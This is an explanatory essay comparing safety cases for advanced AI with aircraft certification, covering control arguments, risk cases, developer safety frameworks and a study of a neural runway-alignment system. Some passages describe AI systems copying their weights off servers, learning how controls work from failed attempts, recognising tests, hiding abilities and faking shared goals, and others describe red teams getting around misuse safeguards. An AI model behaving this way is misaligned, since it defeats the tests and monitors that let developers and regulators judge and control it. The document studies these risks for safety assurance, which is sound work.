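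The goal requires all five sub-goals. Only the third can be shown directly by test results, and those results mean little without the fourth. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but a failed test may only mean that the test was poor. The fine-tuning demonstrations may be too few, or the model may solve the task in a different way from the one they show. A sufficiently advanced model might also hide its ability deliberately. Clymer and co-authors acknowledge that the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning are not well understood.

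### Combining the probabilities

Developers can optionally give each claim in the tree a probability of being valid and combine the results. The authors supply two rules:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The vertical bar means "given that". Fault trees usually multiply plain probabilities at an AND gate, which is correct only if the events are independent. These rules also hold for dependent events, but someone then has to estimate how much one claim depends on another.

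If each of the five sub-goals has a 99 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. The other 5 percent is doubt about the argument, not the risk of a catastrophe, since a model may be harmless even if the argument that it is harmless is wrong. To reduce the doubt to 0.1 percent, each sub-goal would need a probability of about 99.98 percent. It is hard to imagine evidence that could justify such confidence in a red team's skill.

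For the risk from many subsystems, the authors first consider a simple formula. If each of *n* subsystems independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a million subsystems and a risk of one in a million each, the result is 63 percent. The authors reject this model for several reasons, and the one they develop is that developers watch what happens and react. If they catch one AI system trying to copy its weights off the servers, they will not leave the others running as before. In the authors' simplified policy, the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear attempt and keeps them offline until evaluators approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches one:

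P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 90 percent chance of detection, the result is 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.1 percent. It is slightly above 1 percent because 9 percent of attempts fail unnoticed and allow another try. The formula applies only if somebody or something makes an attempt, so the developer multiplies the result by the probability of at least one competent attempt.

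Attempts are not independent, however, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after one unnoticed failure the chance of success rises to 10 percent and the chance of detection falls to 60 percent. The overall chance of success becomes 0.01 + 0.09 × (0.10 ÷ 0.70), or about 2.3 percent, double the earlier estimate. Clymer and co-authors suggest giving the AI systems a generous number of practice attempts before measuring their success rate, to allow for this learning.

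### Comparing 0.1 percent with one in a billion

The paper's example of an acceptable risk is 0.1 percent per deployment. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the aircraft limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition allows:

1,000 × 3,000 × 25 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.075 expected events

On this basis the AI threshold is 75 times stricter than the aircraft limit. But if the deployment lasts one year, 0.1 percent is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is more than 100 times looser. Either limit can come out stricter because the two use different units.

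The two figures also differ in scope, since the aircraft limit applies to one failure condition and the AI threshold to a whole deployment. The British regulators assumed that an aircraft could have a hundred such conditions. If all were exactly at the limit, the fleet could expect 7.5 catastrophic events. Companies deploy new AI systems repeatedly, and a hundred deployments at 0.1 percent each would carry a combined risk of about 9.5 percent if the risks were independent.

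The harms differ more than the units do. If each event kills 300 people aboard an airplane, 0.075 events amount to about 23 expected deaths over the life of the fleet, and the regulator can ground the other aircraft after a first crash. A 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths from a single deployment. If humans permanently lost control of AI systems, they could not correct the design afterward.

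### Confirmation bias and the risk case

The Nimrod review is the best-known warning about safety cases. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review and was by then a judge, returned to its findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He recalled that the Ministry of Defence had paid the original manufacturers to write the aircraft's safety case, and that they left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave called military safety cases in general "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to argue that an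 aircraft was safe. He also warned about goal structuring notation, having seen diagrams several yards long whose complexity gave false comfort.

Nancy Leveson, whose alternative to the aircraft method was introduced in the wheel brake example, attributes the problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. She examined the safety case approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and later summarised her objections in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). She wrote that reviewers have the same bias as authors and that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument an applicant might invent. She added that civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules, has one of the best safety records of any industry.

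Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea oil platforms for the British government, replied to Leveson that the remedy for confirmation bias is a regulator who challenges the case rigorously. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he also objected that she relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he considered a seriously flawed example. Wilkinson and Leveson agree that few rigorous studies have examined whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who specialize in safety cases, reject some objections to the method but accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration.

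Clymer and his co-authors propose a second document, the risk case, in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. The evaluators read both documents and, ideally, hear the two sides debate in person, which Clymer and his co-authors compare to putting the AI system on trial. They want regulators to fund red teams so that the risk case receives at least as much expert effort as the safety case. The term comes from Haddon-Cave, who proposed it as a new name for the safety case itself, so that the people writing it would think about managing risk. He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write it instead of contractors.

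An opposing team directly addresses the bias of the people who wrote the safety case, and it gives reviewers a reason to doubt a persuasive argument. It does not solve Leveson's problem of expertise, since the evaluators now have two technical arguments to judge. It also adds to the cost. Leveson noted that Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Clymer and co-authors partly accept the case for prescriptive rules, since they recommend turning safety case guidelines into fixed standards wherever possible.

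### From inability to safeguards

Other researchers soon adopted the framework's vocabulary. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which is critical of the approach, the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024 and built templates on the framework's argument types. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents an inability argument about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies inability and control arguments to misuse.

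Clymer and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that the AI systems of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any setting they were likely to reach. By May 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to its threshold for high risk, and Anthropic had activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, for a new model. Developers of leading models can no longer base a safety case on the assumption that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe, although neither step proves that a model could cause one.

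Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from that position. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could meaningfully help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The assistant's safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. The developer has to show that the added risk stays below a threshold, and the argument has three main claims:

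- The assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- With the safeguards in place and the developer following its own procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will remain in place and effective throughout the deployment.

To support the second claim, a red team measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer then estimates the expected yearly damage with and without the assistant by multiplying the number of attempts, the average chance of success, and the damage from a successful attempt. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each would cause $1 billion in damage if it succeeded, and the assistant raises the average chance of success from 0.10 to 0.15 percent. The expected damage then rises from $20 million to $30 million a year.

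In this model, safeguards reduce the risk by slowing people down. If a novice needs 30 days with an unrestricted assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and getting around the safeguards takes another 60, the novice reaches the same chance only after 90 days, and many novices will have given up by then.

Testing continues after release because users may find new jailbreaks. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and co-authors simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The one-month rule resembles the inspection interval for a hidden fault in an aircraft, since in both cases the risk depends on how long a weakness can last.

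The numbers are much less reliable than an aircraft's failure rates. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and for several claims the only evidence is expert assessment. They also leave open how to handle harms that a user could cause within days, before the developer could respond.

### What developers publish in 2026

Several leading developers now publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will evaluate and control their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Under the procedure Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February 2025, the company writes what it calls a "safety case" for a model that reaches a critical capability level, and it makes the model generally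 available only if a corporate governance body approves the case. The company published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out the contents and procedures for the company's Risk Reports. In the first report, Anthropic evaluated how far its systems posed catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and the protections in place. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report goes through each type of risk in turn and also covers a model that the company has not released. A report on how much risk remains is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted from a risk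 case, although here the developer is assessing its own product.

GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but points out in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that they still largely depend on self-reporting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. These reviewers examine the company's own account of the risk, whereas Clymer and his co-authors wanted a rival team to write a separate one.

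## Where the aircraft method does not fit AI models

Engineers at GE have tried the aircraft method on a neural network in FAA-sponsored research. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an airplane to the centre line of the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds a neural network that estimates the airplane's distance from the centre line and its angle relative to that line. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and tells the autopilot how to steer. The team treated the system as level A, the strictest level of development assurance.

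The team used a tiny existing open-source network with four small layers and two outputs. Software first reduces each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of a single runway. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chat assistants, is millions of times larger and has no single task. The runway system is therefore an easy test of five premises behind aircraft assessment, and a premise that causes problems there will cause more with a general-purpose model.

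### Engineers can list the functions in advance

A functional hazard assessment starts from a list of functions, and the runway system has essentially one, steering. Following ARP4761, the GE team found four failure conditions in the system and its camera units, such as loss of steering and incorrect steering, and graded all four catastrophic. They also listed two ways the network could contribute. It might misread an image with a distortion not covered in its training, or the filter in front of it might reject an unfamiliar image, leaving the network no input.

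Nobody can write such a list for a model that drafts contracts, writes software and gives medical advice. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides conventional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five, from describing the system's surroundings to checking its safety requirements, depend on knowing the application. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know what the applications will be, because other companies will build them. The FAA does not face this problem because it certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a function in a particular airplane.

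The best reply is to assess the application instead of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) gives the example of a medical advice system, which never needs its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons. Blocking such requests removes a whole class of hazards. For the model itself, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest studying representative applications and borrowing the "design basis" of nuclear engineering, in which engineers design for the largest credible flood instead of listing every possible one. They concede that it may be difficult to find a set of worst cases that covers AI adequately. Assessing the application works well for a product with one purpose, but less well for a chat assistant that anyone can use for anything.

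### Parts have measured failure rates

The fault trees for the wheel brakes needed a failure probability for every valve and sensor. A neural network has test scores instead, and these depend heavily on the test. The GE team trained its network on images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud, yet its average squared error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. When the network was trained only on morning images, its error was about 45 times as large at night as in the morning. A failure rate for such a network would mean little without an exact description of the conditions in which it will operate.

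It is also unclear what should count as a failure. No network is always right, so a wrong answer for a clear image it has never seen does not mean the network is broken. Paul and colleagues decided to count as a failure any output that could cause a failure elsewhere in the system. They did not resolve how to give a model a failure probability comparable to a sensor's.

However, aviation does not put failure rates on software errors or crew mistakes either, so the lack of a number does not by itself rule out the method. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, goes further. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SUBSAFE does not accept probabilistic risk estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. It certifies submarines on facts that inspectors can verify, such as test results and the origin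 of materials.

This reply is strong, but it depends on what replaces the number. For aircraft software, engineers examine the design and gain confidence that few or no faults remain, which makes testing far more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby give a statistical argument for this. If a system has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failure. If they were already 95 percent confident that it had no faults, the same test would make another 100,000 hours without failure likely. That could cover the first year of service, and the experience from that year would support a prediction for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that engineers cannot reach such confidence in a trained network because they do not understand in enough detail how it works.

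### Backup parts fail independently

The GE team used three camera units because a single network has no information beyond its training with which to check its answers, so it cannot detect its own mistakes. The flight management computer must therefore announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule detects errors that differ between the networks. If all three make the same error on a wet runway, their estimates will agree and the computer will steer by them.

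That danger is plausible because the team considered one trained model for the study, and all its training images came from a simulated camera on the right wing. The main text of the report contains no common cause analysis of the three units. The problem is clearer with general-purpose models, because copies of one model share all its weaknesses.

Using different models helps, but nobody can say by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently, because doing so would take about as many tests as confirming a tiny failure rate directly. Some situations are also hard for every system. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test cases would have included this.

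They suggest using diverse systems as nuclear plants do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they go beyond it. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers build and check to the highest standard. The other two make shutdowns rare, and the claim doesn't require multiplying their failure probabilities together. An AI developer could use one model to monitor another in the same way, provided that a simpler and better understood system backed up both.

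### Nobody is trying to cause the failure

The FAA's definition of external events includes bird strikes and bad weather but excludes sabotage, and ARP4761A excludes security threats. The runway study has the same limit. It requires the training data to cover all known "non-adversarial" variations in the images, which would not include a false centre line that somebody painted on the runway.

Deliberate misuse is one of the main hazards for general-purpose models. Unlike birds that collide with an aircraft, human attackers learn from failed attempts, as a misbehaving AI system might. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers use fraudulent messages to get into a computer system and 100 failures help them design the next attempt.

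The model itself may also be an adversary. It may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately hide an ability, whereas a valve behaves the same way on a test bench as in flight. Touzet and colleagues warn that estimates of real-world risk will become less reliable if models do this routinely.

The nuclear and financial industries plan for attackers using "design basis threats", which specify the attacks a system must withstand, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same approach for AI. They also point to British government guidance on treating safety and security together. The control arguments of Clymer and co-authors already assume that a model might try to cause harm. These methods deal better with human attackers than with a deceptive model. The developer has to know how capable the adversary is to set the defences at the right level, and tests will underestimate a model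 that hides its abilities.

### The design stays fixed

An aircraft manufacturer certifies a particular design and has to reassess it after a significant change. AI developers frequently change their models, along with the filters, instructions and tools around them. Paul and colleagues avoided part of this problem by considering only networks that finish training before they enter service. They still found that the software that shrinks the camera images must work identically during development, testing and flight, or the test results may no longer apply. Language models can be just as sensitive to changes, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that further training for a specific task can unintentionally weaken a model's protections.

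Aviation also has to deal with change. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the FAA orders repairs. AI developers could likewise assess each new version and monitor it in use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking early signs that an argument is failing. For example, if a safety case assumes that a self-driving car stays at least one metre from pedestrians, frequent violations show that something is wrong before anybody is hurt.

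Finding and fixing faults works best when there are few of them. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses:

| | Number of faults | How often each fault appears | Share of faults seen after a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | Once in 100 million uses | Practically all |
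| System B | 100,000 | Once in 100 billion uses | About 1 percent |

Developers can repair nearly everything wrong with system A, whereas repairing every fault they had seen in system B would hardly change its failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble system B, so minor failures would become rarer as the models improve, but serious ones might not.

### Development assurance for a trained network

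Several of these replies depend on whether developers can check the development of a trained model as strictly as the aviation industry checks software development. Engineers can trace each requirement for conventional software to the code that implements it, but they generally cannot connect a requirement to any particular part of a neural network.

The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for an alternative way to approve such software. A product must have all three properties:

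- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The developer argues for each property from a set of premises and must support every premise with evidence, much as in a safety case. Under the GE team's version of intent, the training data must match the conditions the airplane will meet. For correctness, the people who qualify the network for certification use data that its developers have not seen.

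Innocuity caused the most difficulty, because nobody can go through a network and pick out the parts that serve no requirement. Paul and colleagues instead require the developer to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard and deal with each one, either in the requirements for the network or in those for the equipment that receives its output. The rule about three disagreeing estimates is one such requirement on the receiving equipment. Paul and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove that a list of possible contributions to hazards is complete.

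The study produced a revised set of arguments and some sample requirements. The team did not gather the evidence needed to show that the runway system has the three properties, and the report does not represent FAA policy. The team calls the approach promising but leaves open how to test whether a set of images represents real conditions, how to define an unfamiliar image so that the filter can reject it, and how to detect a network's failures during operation.

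Development assurance has a partial equivalent for small networks with a narrow task. Developers can control the training data, keep the test data separate and restrict the inputs. But they cannot yet inspect the finished network and explain why it will behave correctly, and much of the confidence in conventional software comes from being able to do this. For a general-purpose model, even intent is hard to establish, because nobody has a complete definition of how the model should behave in every use.

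In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. The GE team did not use it in their July 2026 report. They proposed keeping the existing standards for an aircraft's conventional hardware and software, but applying the Overarching Properties to the neural network because those standards may not be adequate for machine learning.

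### Relying on the architecture

Bloomfield and Rushby would put as little trust as possible in the network and get the assurance from the system around it. In the simplest case, a conventional program acts as a guard. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can tell when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. The safety argument holds however badly the AI flies, because it depends only on these two systems, which engineers know how to check.

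A guard is much harder to build when it has to interpret its surroundings. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians must recognise them, which usually takes machine learning. In 2018, the sensors of an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the car killed her. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have made the same errors.

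An external guard can check some of a language model's outputs but not others. If a model writes a computer program or a plan, a conventional tool can often check the result, regardless of how the model produced it. If somebody asks a model to rewrite an essay, a guard cannot tell from the text whether the person is improving their English or plagiarising. Developers often build protections into the model, but these depend on the same understanding of the situation as the answers they are meant to check. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to provide interfaces for other companies to attach external guards suited to their own applications.

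They do not claim that this solves the problem for general-purpose models. When the guard also uses machine learning, they call the assurance weak. Their approach is most convincing where the developer can narrow the task until a conventional program can check it. Narrowing the task would give up some of the generality that makes these models useful.

### Safety before deployment

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object that most safety cases for advanced AI start when the model is ready for release. The developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to deploy. They want the safety case to begin much earlier. An airplane is considered safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only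 part of the evidence. Clymer and co-authors limited their framework to deployment decisions, but noted that developers could adapt it to training decisions.

The York researchers also find that the field has no consistent way of identifying hazards. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. They criticise some of the arguments too. One published template cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

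*Clear, Compelling Arguments* proposes that developers follow the routine of conventional safety engineering. They would identify each hazard, remove it if possible and otherwise reduce the risk. They would record this work in a hazard log, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, a model may learn about biological weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all such material, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. The paper also includes a sketch of a diagram in goal structuring notation for two hazards: weapons knowledge and a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. The argument for each hazard covers development, deployment and the period after release.

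Habli and colleagues set out a broader approach in 2025, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. It involves assessing the whole system in its setting, weighing safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, and drawing on established safety practice.

The objection about timing is persuasive, because meeting it would require something close to development assurance from AI developers. The proposed remedy is less developed. The evidence in the York diagram comes from published research on various models and methods, so it does not show that any particular model is safe. The authors would judge the remaining risk by a British rule under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They observe that an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinitely severe. If so, no cost would be disproportionate, and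 somebody would still have to set a limit.

Risk modelling could fill part of the gap in hazard identification. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, define it as mapping the routes from a hazard to harm and estimating how likely and severe each one is. They argue that a safety case cannot replace this work, because a safety case's author looks for the minimum evidence needed to support a claim of safety, while a risk modeller looks for as many routes to harm as possible. The results can serve as evidence in the safety case, for instance to support the claim that the developer has found and estimated all the key hazards.

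The estimates would rely heavily on expert judgement. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest tasks a model could solve and asked how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. To combine the answers, Touzet and colleagues recommend methods that let the probability of one step depend on other steps, such as Bayesian networks, but the result is still informed opinion expressed as a number.

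Aviation combines probabilities with fixed rules. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the most severe AI risks, rather than probabilities alone, and they call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe because today's models are too opaque to provide such guarantees. An external guard can already provide one, but only for behaviour that a conventional program can check.
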